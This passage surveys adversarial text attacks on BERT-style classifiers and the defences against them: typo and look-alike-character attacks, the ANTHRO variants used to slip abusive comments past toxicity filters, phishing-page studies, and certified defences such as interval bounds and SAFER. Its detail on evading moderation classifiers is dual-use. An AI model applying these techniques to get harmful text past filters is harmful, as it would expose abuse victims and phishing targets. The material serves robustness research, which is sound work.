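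| Defence | Words still wrong | Distinct outputs | Accuracy after one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Spelling checker | 11.2% | – | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The share of words still wrong comes from a harder test, where every word of four or more letters had a typo. Retraining BERT on altered sentences helped far less than spelling correction. The retrained model's accuracy was 47.0% after one edit and 20.2% after two, because what it learned about some misspelled words did not carry over to others.

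Earlier evidence for spelling correction was weaker than its reputation. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character-level attacks out of their survey because spelling checkers can reverse them, citing a 2017 paper by Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues. That paper introduced the type of recogniser that Pruthi and colleagues adapted, but tested it only on words in the recogniser's own vocabulary. The test therefore left out rare and unfamiliar words, which offer attackers the best opportunities.

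#### Fewer distinct outputs

The recogniser with the fewest mistakes was not the hardest to attack. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call *sensitivity*. Take a sentence $s$ and the $n$ misspelled versions $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ that an attacker could produce by altering one of its words. If $W$ is the recogniser and $V$ converts its output into the classifier's input, the sensitivity is

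$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of distinct values among } V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))}{n}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ means the average over sentences.

An attacker needs only one output that fools the classifier. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 misspellings of a word produce 20 distinct outputs, and each has an independent 10% chance of changing the classifier's answer. The attack succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. If the 200 misspellings produce only two outputs, the probability falls to $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$, even if both outputs are wrong.

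The clearest evidence comes from comparing the version that passes unknown words through with the one that replaces them with "a", a neutral word. The two make almost the same number of mistakes, but using "a" cuts distinct outputs from 30.3% to 11.3% and raises accuracy after two edits from 58.5% to 68.0%. The "a" version's lead over the second recogniser is too small to mean much.

However, falling back on the neutral word can make a model less accurate on unaltered text. In a test on 200 sentence pairs, BERT had to decide whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. The fallback lowered its accuracy on unaltered pairs from 89.0% to 84.0% because it replaced some correctly spelled names.

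#### A typo in every word

Pruthi and colleagues limited the attacker to one or two edits per sentence. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, allowed one edit in every word, with the first and last letters still fixed. Under that rule, "The movie was miserable" has more than 431 million possible versions, including "thae mvie wis misreable".

Under these rules, BERT with the neutral-word recogniser was 53.2% accurate on film review sentences and averaged 35.3% across six tasks, compared with an average of 6.6% for BERT alone. Jones and colleagues searched only a tiny part of the possible misspellings, so a more thorough attacker would probably have lowered accuracy further.

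Their own defence takes the idea of fewer outputs further. It groups words that an attacker could turn into the same misspelling, such as "at" and "abet", which can both become "aet". It then gives each group a single code and trains the classifier on the codes. Putting every word in one group would make typos harmless but leave the classifier unable to tell words apart, so the grouping is a compromise. In about two-thirds of the film review sentences, all permitted misspellings produced exactly the same codes. Average accuracy was 71.3% against the worst possible typos. On unaltered text it was 76.1%, compared with 86.2% for ordinary BERT.

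These figures hold only while the attacker follows the rules, and the codes mostly failed against Charmer once it could change first letters. But in the reading research, readers had the most trouble with swaps involving first letters, so an attacker who drops that rule also makes the text somewhat harder to read.

### The traces a misspelling leaves

Software can detect most misspellings without understanding the text. Most are not words, so a dictionary lookup flags them. They also split into unusual sequences of tokens, as "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", did.

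The number and position of the errors add further evidence. Suppose that people accidentally misspell 2% of their words and that each error is independent of the others. The probability of three or more misspellings in a text of 20 words is then

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.02^k\, 0.98^{20-k} \approx 1 - 0.668 - 0.272 - 0.053 = 0.007$$

or about 0.7%. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. Søby and colleagues counted 1,099 spelling errors in 127,957 words of Danish exam essays, which is a rate of about 0.9%. The 10% in the last row is an assumption for very careless typing.

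| Words misspelled by accident | At least one error in 20 words | Three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 16% | 0.06% |
| 2% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 88% | 32% |

Three misspellings would be remarkable in 20 words of an exam essay and unremarkable in a hurried message.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, because some people misspell far more than others. If one writer in ten misspells 10% of words and the rest misspell about 1.1%, the average is still 2%, but the share of 20-word texts with three or more errors rises to about 3%. A website that treated all such texts as attacks would mostly flag people who spell badly.

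The position of the errors better distinguishes attacks from accidents, because an attack targets the words that most influence the classifier's decision, while accidental typos can fall almost anywhere. If each of the 20 words is equally likely to contain an error, two accidental typos hit the two most influential words once in 190 cases, and three hit the three most influential once in 1,140. The true odds are less extreme, since long words offer more chances for a typo and also tend to carry more of the meaning. The classifier's owner can rank the words by influence as an attacker would, by deleting each in turn.

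### What these checks miss

A single typo is too common to count as evidence of an attack. At the 2% rate, a third of genuine 20-word texts contain at least one, and one was enough to lower BERT's accuracy to 45.8%. Readers also tend to attribute typos to a person. In the survey by Tonni and colleagues, they gave most misspelled reviews a score on the human side of the scale, though on average they found them more suspicious than the originals. A spelling corrector, however, can repair accidental and deliberate typos in the same way, without establishing who made them.

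Some edits turn one real word into another, which a dictionary check cannot detect. Swapping two letters turns "from" into "form" and "there" into "three". Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, found 1,372 English words that can become another word when their internal letters change order, about 0.12% of the distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of texts. This share understates the problem, because the corpus contains many strings that rarely occur, while some of the 1,372 words are very common. Together, the 1,372 words occur about 2.5 million times in a corpus of roughly 100 million words, an average of 1,828 times each.

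Context usually reveals the intended word. Sperduti and Moreo took 2.55 million sentences and hid words whose letters can be rearranged to spell other words. BERT rated the original word more likely than the alternatives 96.58% of the time. The rest of each sentence was spelled correctly, though, and an attacker would look for the 3.42% of cases where BERT failed. Dropping or inserting a letter can also produce a real word, as when an attack changed "likes" to "lies".

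People are not good at catching these errors either. *What impacts success in proofreading?* (Mouthaan and Vitello, 2022) reports that readers particularly struggle with words that sound alike, such as "to" and "too", and tend to skim or skip common words. Misspellings that produce another real word are therefore the most likely to go unnoticed and also the most likely to change the meaning.

Correctors also make mistakes. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, putting the recogniser in front of BERT lowered average accuracy on unaltered text from 86.2% to 78.2%. On the hardest of the six tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 54.9%. Correctors can easily mistake names, slang and technical terms for errors, and these are common in informal writing.

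The recognisers of 2019 were small networks with limited vocabularies. Newer work such as *LMSpell* (2025) uses pre-trained language models for spelling correction. These models are trained on far more text and should recover "graced" from "gaced" more reliably. But accuracy on ordinary typos was a poor guide to security in the older systems, so the newer ones also need testing against attackers who choose misspellings to exploit the corrector.

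### Look-alike and invisible characters

Misspellings are visible on the page, whereas attacks that use look-alike or invisible characters leave the reader nothing to notice. The stored text is still plainly abnormal, so a program that compares character codes immediately finds the Cyrillic "a" that Boucher and colleagues put into "paypal".

Detecting a look-alike character is easier than deciding what to do about it. Unicode, the standard that assigns character codes, includes rules for *normalisation*, which replace variants of a character with one standard form. These rules convert the extra-wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting, for example, but don't change the Cyrillic "a", because it is a letter of another alphabet. A defender therefore needs a separate table of look-alikes, or a rule that flags words with letters from more than one alphabet. A defender can also turn the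 text into an image and run character recognition on it, so that the classifier receives roughly what a reader would see, but this takes more computation and introduces recognition errors.

Software can delete invisible characters before classification, but some have legitimate uses. Persian spelling requires an invisible character that keeps neighbouring letters from joining, and many emoji are made of several symbols linked by an invisible joiner. Removing all invisible characters would damage ordinary messages, so a filter has to keep them where the writing system or an emoji requires them and remove them elsewhere, such as in the middle of an English word.

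## Altered spellings that people write themselves, and whether an attack must go unnoticed

People also alter spellings on purpose, without an attack program. They write "democRATs" to insult a party, "diiirty" for emphasis, or "republikan", which is pronounced like the correct spelling. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 spelling variants from English text online and built an attack, ANTHRO, that uses them.

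Earlier character-level attacks follow rules that their designers invented, and they produce many misspellings that hardly anybody types. Le and colleagues generated every variant that TextBugger could make of over 3,000 offensive words, and found only 7.1% of these variants in 34 million comments on news sites, compared with 55.7% for ANTHRO. The comparison favours ANTHRO because some of its variants came from other comments on news sites, but this does not affect TextBugger's low figure.

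### Grouping variants by sound and spelling

The variants come from 18.3 million texts in nine collections, including tweets, Wikipedia comments, Reddit posts and search queries. Le and colleagues chose collections with a lot of offensive text because they expected them to contain many altered spellings.

The method assumes that a variant sounds like the original word. It builds on Soundex, an old code for indexing surnames that keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits. Consonants that sound alike share a digit, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The new version, SOUNDEX++, also treats a symbol that resembles a letter as that letter, and it can keep more than the first letter. When it keeps the first two, "democrats" and "demokRATs" both become DE5263, and "dirty" and "dirrrty" both become DI630.

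Words with the same code can still be quite different, so a second test limits the edit distance. If $S$ is the sound code and $C$ is the set of all strings in the collected texts, the variants of a word $w$ are

$$V_d(w) = \{\, v \in C : S(v) = S(w) \ \text{ and } \ \text{Lev}(v, w) \le d \,\}$$

where $\text{Lev}$ is the Levenshtein distance. Ignoring capitals, "demokRATs" is one edit from "democrats" and passes with $d = 1$. "Dirrrty" has two extra letters and passes only with $d = 2$. The attack experiments used $d = 1$, which left out many of the more inventive spellings.

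Neither test checks meaning. "Dirt" would count as a variant of "dirty" because the two words have the same code and are one edit apart. The 600,000 strings therefore probably include ordinary words and accidental typos, and the collection does not record why anyone wrote them.

### How the collected spellings affected classifiers and readers

ANTHRO ranks the words of a text as TextBugger does, then replaces each in turn with the collected variant that most lowers the classifier's confidence. Le and colleagues used it to attack a version of BERT that ignores capitals and RoBERTa, a related model from 2019 that does not ignore them. The classifiers detected toxic comments, hate speech or cyberbullying, and the attack was meant to make them label abusive texts as harmless.

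This table averages the success rates over the three tasks. "Corrected" means that software first removed accents, replaced look-alike characters and corrected the spelling.

| Source of the misspellings | BERT | BERT, corrected | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger's rules | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| Collected variants (ANTHRO) | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |
| Both together | 89% | 83% | 92% | 91% |

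The paper's main figures, 83% and 91%, are for the combined attack on corrected text. On their own, the collected variants fooled BERT less often than TextBugger did. They did better against RoBERTa, partly because changing capitalization, as in "democRATs", changes that model's input.

Le and colleagues then compared ANTHRO with TextBugger on toxic comments that both attacks had altered successfully. Readers saw the original comment with both altered versions and chose which version better kept its meaning or, in a separate task, which one a person was more likely to have written. A score of 0.5 would mean no preference.

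| Readers | ANTHRO keeps the meaning better | ANTHRO looks more human |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Professional annotators | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The paper describes these results as improvements of over 50% in meaning and 40% in stealth, calculated relative to a score of 0.5. Each score is based on only about 50 judgements. Readers found "stuupid" a more believable typo than "sutpid", and preferred "gaarbage" to TextBugger's "garage", which is a different word. But because readers chose between two altered texts, the results don't show how many would suspect either one.

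The success rates are also a poor guide to how often people's own spellings get past a filter, because the attack uses the most damaging variant of each word, which people don't do when they write. One experiment came closer to ordinary writing by replacing half the words in 200 toxic comments with randomly chosen variants. This lowered the precision of Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, from 0.95 to 0.82. Precision here is presumably the share of comments recognised as toxic, since all of them were. The combined attack lowered it to 0.12.

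These tests used 2022 systems and English text. Le and colleagues did not measure how common altered spellings are in ordinary writing, or whether the original posts had got past any filter. ANTHRO is a useful record of what people write, but we can't use it to estimate how often such writing defeats current systems.

### The case for dropping the requirement

People who write "democRATs" want readers to notice the word "rat". Chen and colleagues argue that many real attackers also have little reason to hide their changes. They limit this argument to security, and accept that keeping changes small matters when researchers use altered texts for other purposes, such as training a model.

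A security test should limit the attacker only in ways that real attackers are limited. Someone who sends an abusive message through a filter needs the filter to accept it and the victim to understand it. The victim may notice the odd spelling and be just as hurt. A test that counts only inconspicuous changes leaves out attacks this person would use, so it makes the filter look safer than it is. Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar point about research on stop signs subtly altered to confuse self-driving cars, since a vandal could knock the sign over instead. They looked for a real system that an attacker could threaten only with indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling example.

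Chen and colleagues also object to the data and assumptions common in attack research. Of 11 earlier attack papers in their survey, only three used fake news or hate speech, and the rest used tasks such as classifying film reviews. Most attacks also need confidence scores and hundreds of queries, whereas a person posting a comment learns only whether the filter accepted it. They therefore treat fooling the detector, preserving the harmful message and using few queries as an attacker's main goals, and small changes and fluent text as secondary.

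To test attacks under these conditions, they assembled Advbench, a set of ten datasets covering misinformation, fake reviews, abuse, spam and leaks of sensitive information. The attacks targeted BERT and had access only to its decisions. Three annotators rated how much of its harmful or deceptive content each altered text kept, from 0 (none) to 2 (all). The success rates in this table cover one dataset per task, and the content scores cover two.

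| Attack | Success, hateful tweets | Content kept, abuse | Success, product reviews | Content kept, fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 0.87 | 9.0% | 1.71 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 0.94 | 18.8% | 1.27 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 0.35 | 43.0% | 0.45 |
| DeepWordBug, lighter setting | 56.4% | 1.45 | 9.3% | 2.00 |
| Chen and colleagues' own attack | 72.4% | 1.98 | 38.7% | 1.78 |

BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug fooled the classifier on about the same share of hateful tweets, but BERT-Attack removed most of the abuse in the process. A filter is right to accept a tweet that is no longer abusive. These results support the claim that researchers should first check whether the harmful message is still there.

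Chen and colleagues built an attack that imitates how ordinary users alter text, without trying to keep it fluent. The attack kept nearly all of the abuse in hateful tweets, which averaged 14 words, but the altered versions differed from the originals by an average of 1,083 characters, many times the length of the original tweets. Even a crude check might flag such a post. Ignoring fluency also did not make every filter easy to fool, since no attack in the study succeeded on more than 6.5% of spam emails.

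There is less evidence about real attackers. It consists mainly of a few altered posts from Chinese social media, practitioners' experience, and an earlier security study of images that promote illicit services. It shows that some people use conspicuous changes, but not how often they do so or how well this works.

### When the reader has to believe the text

Dyrmishi and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that fake news, hate speech, spam and phishing are meant for human readers, so a text that gets past the filter but doesn't work on its reader is no real threat. In one of their examples, an attack got a fake news story past a detector by changing the names in it, but hardly anyone would believe a story that mentions "Donald Hobo".

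Tonni and colleagues respond directly to Chen and colleagues. They accept the example of the offensive message but point to phishing emails and fake reviews, where the reader's impression decides whether the attack works. Neither their survey nor the one by Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether scams fail when readers are suspicious.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), comes closer. They trained a detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords) and altered phishing pages until the detector missed them. In two studies, 470 people judged whether screenshots of well-known brands' pages were legitimate. One group saw ordinary phishing pages among the real ones, and the other saw altered phishing pages.

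| Phishing pages | Share that people spotted |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Altered by the researchers, all kinds | 62% |
| Altered by adding typos | 85% |
| Real pages that had got past a commercial detector | 63% |

The other three kinds of alteration fooled people about as well as unaltered phishing pages did. People tended to overlook even a new background image, which changes far more of the screen than a typo. This is good evidence that misspellings make readers suspicious, at least on a large company's page, where they expect correct spelling. All participants knew that the study was about phishing, so people who are just logging in would probably spot fewer fakes.

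Suspicion makes an attack less effective but doesn't necessarily make it fail. The detector caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages. If the remaining 2% deceive 49% of the people who see them, the overall success rate is $0.02 \times 0.49$, or about 1%. A page with typos deceives only 15%, but if a share $p$ of such pages gets past the detector, the overall rate is $0.15\,p$, which exceeds 1% once $p$ is above about 6.5%. An attacker who can reach many people cheaply may therefore accept that most of them will notice something wrong.

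### Which constraint each reader calls for

The two sides agree on more than the title of Chen and colleagues' paper suggests. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the attack, and they exempt systems that involve no people. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about which cases are typical. The reader's role in each case is a better guide than a general rule to which constraints an attack should meet.

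| Reader's role | Example | What the altered text needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived | The recipient of a phishing email, or a shopper reading a fake review | The intended message, and no sign that makes the reader distrust it |
| Complicit | Someone who knowingly downloads a pirated book | The original content |
| Targeted, but not deceived | The victim of an abusive comment | A message that the victim understands |
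| Absent | Nobody, because only ranking software processes the text | Whatever the software must receive for the attacker to benefit |

An attack meant to deceive a reader must meet the non-suspicion constraint, but it doesn't necessarily have to resemble an original text. A phisher can write a new email from scratch, so limits on edit distance or on the number of changed words matter here only if they make the text more believable.

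An altered text meant for a complicit reader only has to keep its meaning. Much the same is true of abuse, even though the victim is not on the attacker's side, because suspecting that the text was altered would not prevent the harm. Dyrmishi and colleagues list hate speech alongside phishing, but their objection to altered hate speech is that readers may no longer find it hateful, which is a failure of validity.

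If nobody reads the text, the attacker can ignore how it would look to people. The text may still have to carry some content, just as altered malware must still run.

Advbench includes both abusive comments, which only have to be understood, and fake reviews, which have to be believed, so a single ranking of goals does not suit both. DeepWordBug received a perfect 2.00 for preserving the content of fake reviews, but nobody asked whether a shopper would trust a review with those misspellings.

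One text can also have several readers. A pirated book may please the person who downloads it but still attract a moderator's attention. Gilmer and colleagues note that less noticeable changes can keep an attack usable for longer and make it easier to deny. They also describe a face-recognition camera used to keep certain people out of a building. If nobody is on duty, an intruder can wear any disguise that fools the camera, but a guard would stop anyone in an obvious mask.

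## Defence experiments and mathematical guarantees

Spelling correction cannot stop synonym attacks, so defences against them change how the classifier learns or the text it receives. Researchers usually test these defences by attacking the defended classifier and counting the texts it still gets right, which shows only that those attacks failed. Since 2019, some researchers have instead tried to prove that no alteration in a stated set can change the classifier's answer. Such a proof for a given text is called a *certificate*.

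### Three defences tested by attack

Adversarial training adds altered texts, with their original labels, to the training data. Wang and colleagues used PWWS, the WordNet attack, to produce extra examples amounting to 10% of each training set. This hardly helped a WordCNN classifier of long film reviews, whose accuracy under a new PWWS attack rose from 4.4% to 5.3%. The researchers suspect that the training needs far more altered texts than such slow attacks can supply. Random alterations are faster to produce. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added four randomly altered copies of every review to a similar network's training data, and its accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2%.

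Wang and colleagues propose Synonym Encoding, a defence that replaces synonyms with a shared code before the text reaches the classifier. The algorithm goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest. For each word, it identifies as neighbours up to ten words within a fixed distance in counter-fitted embeddings. A word without a code takes the code of its nearest neighbour that has one, or becomes its own code if no neighbour has one yet. The algorithm then assigns the same code to any neighbours that still lack one. If "movie" comes first, for example, its neighbours "film" and "flick" both become "movie", so replacing "film" with "flick" does not change the classifier's input.

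Random substitution defences add variation to a text's wording instead of removing it. Wang and Wang replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms, both when training the classifier and when using it. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) presents RS&V, a method that leaves the classifier unchanged. RS&V makes 25 copies of an incoming text and replaces 60% to 80% of the words in each with random synonyms, sparing the most common words. It then adds up the classifier's scores for each label across the copies. If the label with the highest total differs from the classifier's label for the incoming text, RS&V reports an attack and gives the label with the highest total instead.

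The method assumes that an attacker's words work only in combination, so random changes are likely to break their effect. In one example, TextFooler changed "Tabbed Browsing Flaws Detected" to "Tabbed searches mistakes Detected", among other changes to a technology article, and the classifier labelled the article as world news. The vote restored the correct label, although one of the copies said that a flaw "blue users at risk" instead of "puts users at risk".

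This table shows accuracy on IMDB film reviews, with and without a PWWS attack. The first figure in each pair is for the classifier alone and the second is for the classifier with the defence.

| Defence | Classifier | Unaltered reviews | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | WordCNN | 88.7% / 89.1% | 4.4% / 5.3% |
| Adversarial training | BERT | 92.3% / 92.5% | 40.7% / 52.2% |
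| Synonym Encoding | WordCNN | 88.7% / 86.8% | 4.4% / 71.1% |
| Synonym Encoding | BERT | 92.3% / 89.5% | 40.7% / 89.3% |
| Random substitution (Wang and Wang) | WordCNN | 87.6% / 87.8% | 13.5% / 81.2% |
| RS&V | WordCNN | 87.2% / 86.3% | 1.5% / 80.2% |
| RS&V | BERT | 91.9% / 92.1% | 26.7% / 88.2% |

Each of the three studies trained its own classifiers and attacked between 200 and 1,000 reviews, so small differences between the defences mean little. Synonym Encoding and both forms of random substitution restored most of the accuracy lost to the attacks and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by less than three percentage points.

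### What an attacker who knows the defence could still do

With Synonym Encoding, BERT scored 89.3% on IMDB under each of three attacks, almost the same as with no attack. A likely reason is that the attacks and the defence took their synonyms from the same embeddings. An attacker who knew this could use another source, such as HowNet, or look for neighbouring words with different codes. Such words exist because a word between two groups can join only one of them. Which group it joins depends on the order in which the algorithm processes the words, and the defence became much weaker when Wang and colleagues shuffled that order.

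Giving every chain of neighbours a single code would close these gaps but ruin the classifier. Jia and colleagues calculated that, in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would share one code, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Wang, Xiong and He tested RS&V against attacks that could query the whole defended system, with WordCNN classifying AG News articles. Accuracy stayed between 81.4% and 89.4% under five attacks. In the same test, an earlier defence that replaces rare words with common synonyms had an accuracy of between 42.7% and 50.9%, compared with at least 75.8% when the attacks could not query it. Wang, Xiong and He suggest that the attacks evaded this earlier defence by using common words.

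RS&V probably succeeds partly because its scores vary randomly from one query to the next, which interferes with attacks that rely on small changes in confidence. An attacker could submit each candidate text several times and average the scores, though this would take more queries. None of the five attacks does this, so the test does not show how well RS&V would work against an attack designed for it.

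### Why nobody can test every alteration

An attack can also miss most of a classifier's weaknesses. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained a character-based classifier of film review sentences on examples from HotFlip, an attack that could replace up to three letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. The classifier was then 74.9% accurate under HotFlip, but only 25.8% accurate when they tried every permitted combination of typos. HotFlip missed, for example, the typo "sern" for "seen" in "you've seen them a million times".

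They could try every combination because the rules were narrow, with only one permitted replacement for each letter. That sentence has 26 letters, so the number of versions with one, two or three typos is

$$\binom{26}{1} + \binom{26}{2} + \binom{26}{3} = 26 + 325 + 2{,}600 = 2{,}951$$

Synonym swaps soon produce too many possible texts to check one by one. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five options, counting the original word, there are $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, possible texts. A computer that classified a million texts per second would need about three years to check them all. Half of the IMDB reviews have at least $10^{31}$ permitted versions under the rules Jia and colleagues used.

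### Interval bound propagation

A guarantee avoids this count by calculating how far any permitted text could move the classifier's score. *Interval bound propagation* replaces each number inside the network with a range that is certain to contain it for every permitted text.

Take the text "good film", and suppose that an attacker may replace "good" with "fine" or "nice", and "film" with "movie". In this invented example, each word has an embedding of two numbers:

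- good (3, 1), fine (2, 0), nice (3, 2)
- film (1, 1), movie (1, 0)

The classifier adds the two words' embeddings to get $x_1$ and $x_2$, and then computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - 1), \qquad \text{score} = 2h_1 - h_2 + 3$$

It outputs "positive" if the score is above 0. For "good film", $x_1$ is 4 and $x_2$ is 2, so the score is $4 - 1 + 3 = 6$. The ranges for all permitted texts follow.

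| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| First number of "good", "fine" or "nice" | 2 | 3 |
| Second number of "good", "fine" or "nice" | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1$, after adding "film" or "movie" | 3 | 4 |
| $x_2$, after adding "film" or "movie" | 0 | 3 |
| $h_1$ | 0 | 4 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| Score | 1 | 11 |

The lowest value of $x_1 - x_2$ comes from the lowest $x_1$ and the highest $x_2$. More generally, if a layer computes a weighted sum with weights $a_j$ and constant $b$, and each input lies between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$, the lowest possible result is

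$$\sum_{a_j > 0} a_j \ell_j + \sum_{a_j < 0} a_j u_j + b$$

Swapping $\ell_j$ and $u_j$ gives the highest.

The score in the example cannot fall below 1, so the classifier labels all six possible texts positive, and we can calculate this without listing them. For the 20-word sentence, this method would require looking up the embeddings of 100 words instead of classifying 95 trillion texts.

However, the ranges are usually wider than necessary. The lowest score of any real text in the example is 3, for "nice film". The bound is 1 because the method allows $x_1$ and $x_2$ to both be 3, but no real text has both values, since $x_1$ is 3 only with "fine" and $x_2$ only with "nice". If the constant in the score were 1 instead of 3, all six texts would still be positive, but the bound would be −1 and the method could not certify the text.

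In a real network, this slack grows from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues therefore train the classifier to keep the ranges narrow where it matters. If $L$ is the ordinary training loss and $L_{\text{worst}}$ is the highest loss that the ranges allow, they minimise

$$(1-\kappa)\,L + \kappa\,L_{\text{worst}}$$

where $\kappa$ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. They tested this on IMDB reviews, with up to eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings as the permitted substitutes for each word and a language model to reject the least plausible ones. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test texts for which the method proves that every permitted version gets the correct label.

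| Training of the network | Unaltered reviews | Under the genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

If the best possible attacker could use only these substitutes, accuracy would have to lie between the values in the last two columns. For the specially trained network, those values differ by less than one percentage point. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours. Obtaining the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by eight percentage points.

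Typos need a different starting region because, if any letter may change, a simple range for each position also covers texts in which every letter has changed. Huang and colleagues take the region spanned by all versions of a text with a single typo and stretch it by the number of permitted typos. A classifier trained with these bounds was 73.1% accurate against every combination of up to three typos, compared with 25.8% for the one trained on HotFlip's examples. On unaltered sentences, their accuracy was 74.2% and 79.0%, respectively.

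Both studies used small networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too wide to be useful for BERT.

### Randomised smoothing in SAFER

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) present *SAFER*, a method that works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's answers. For each word, SAFER has a list of up to 100 related words, including the word itself. It creates many versions of a text by replacing every word with a random choice from its list, then returns the label the classifier assigns most often. Let $g(X, c)$ be the probability that a random version of text $X$ gets label $c$.

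When an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the two words' lists usually overlap, so the altered text produces many of the same random versions as the original. Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of its list that word $i$ has in common with any of its permitted synonyms. If the attacker may change all $n$ words, no label's probability can change by more than

$$d = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

In the worst case, the correct label $y$ loses $d$ and its closest rival $y_B$ gains $d$. SAFER therefore certifies the text if

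$$g(X, y) - g(X, y_B) > 2d$$

If an attacker can change two words and the overlap is 90% for each, then $d = 1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. If 85% of the random versions get the correct label and 15% get the other, the lead is 0.70. SAFER certifies the text because this exceeds $2d = 0.38$. With ten such words, $d$ is about 0.65, and SAFER could not certify the text even if every random version got the correct label.

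To increase the overlap, SAFER builds its lists from chains of synonyms. If a group of words linked this way has fewer than 100 members, they all share the same list. Replacing one member with another then leaves the random versions unchanged and adds nothing to $d$.

SAFER estimates the probabilities from a sample of random versions, so a certificate holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence, such as 99%. The certificate applies to the voting system, not to the original classifier.

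SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB with BERT. Ordinary BERT was 91% accurate on unaltered reviews and 20.1% accurate under TextFooler. With a small network, SAFER certified 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for the interval method of Jia and colleagues. The interval method had certified 74.2% in its own paper, but the two papers used different synonym lists, so certified accuracies are not directly comparable across papers. On Amazon reviews, SAFER certified only 24.92% with the small network.

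The results also depend on the length of SAFER's lists, as this test of the small network on IMDB shows.

| Maximum words per list | Unaltered reviews | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Short lists overlap too little to certify many texts. Long ones bring in so many unrelated words that the classifier makes more mistakes.

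### S-GBT and a misleading figure for certified accuracy

A method from June 2026, by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limits how sharply the network's output can respond to changes in the word embeddings. It covers two older types of network, LSTMs and convolutional networks. For output $F_i$, let $M_{ij}$ be an upper limit on the slope with respect to input number $j$, and let $T_{ijk}$ be an upper limit on the second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope itself changes. If an attack changes the embeddings by $\delta$, then

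$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

The training penalises large values of both $M$ and $T$, which makes the network smoother. But $M$ already limits the slope for every possible input, so the first sum alone bounds the change. Adding the second sum can only loosen this bound, even if penalising $T$ during training makes the network harder to attack.

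The paper reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a convolutional network that sorts Yahoo! Answers texts into ten topics. This figure is the share of 1,000 texts that the network still classified correctly under the particle swarm attack, not the share that the inequality certifies, which the paper does not report.

All 1,000 were texts that the network had classified correctly before the attack. Its accuracy on unaltered texts was only 63.3%, compared with 72.6% for an ordinary network. Multiplying 63.3% by its 90.7% accuracy on the attacked texts suggests that it would correctly classify about 57% of all texts under attack. Bouri and colleagues give 67.3% for the best earlier method and claim an improvement of 23.4 points. However, every earlier method in their table scores lower under attack than on unaltered texts, which would be expected if the earlier methods' figures covered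 all texts. If they do, S-GBT did worse than the best earlier method on this dataset.

### Guarantees against misspellings

Interval bounds assume that a text has a fixed length, but inserting or deleting a letter moves everything after it. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, by three of Charmer's designers, presents a method that handles both. It calculates $G$, the most that one edit can change the correct label's lead over a rival. If the smallest lead is $m$ and $G$ is the same for every rival, the label is safe for at least

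$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{m}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a lead of 2.5 and $G = 1$, the text is safe for two edits. The method finds a limit for each layer and multiplies these limits to get $G$. During training, it rescales each layer to keep $G$ at or below 1.

The best network for AG News was 74.80% accurate on unaltered articles.

| Accuracy on AG News | One edit | Two edits |
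|---|---|---|
| Under Charmer | 62.20% | 46.47% |
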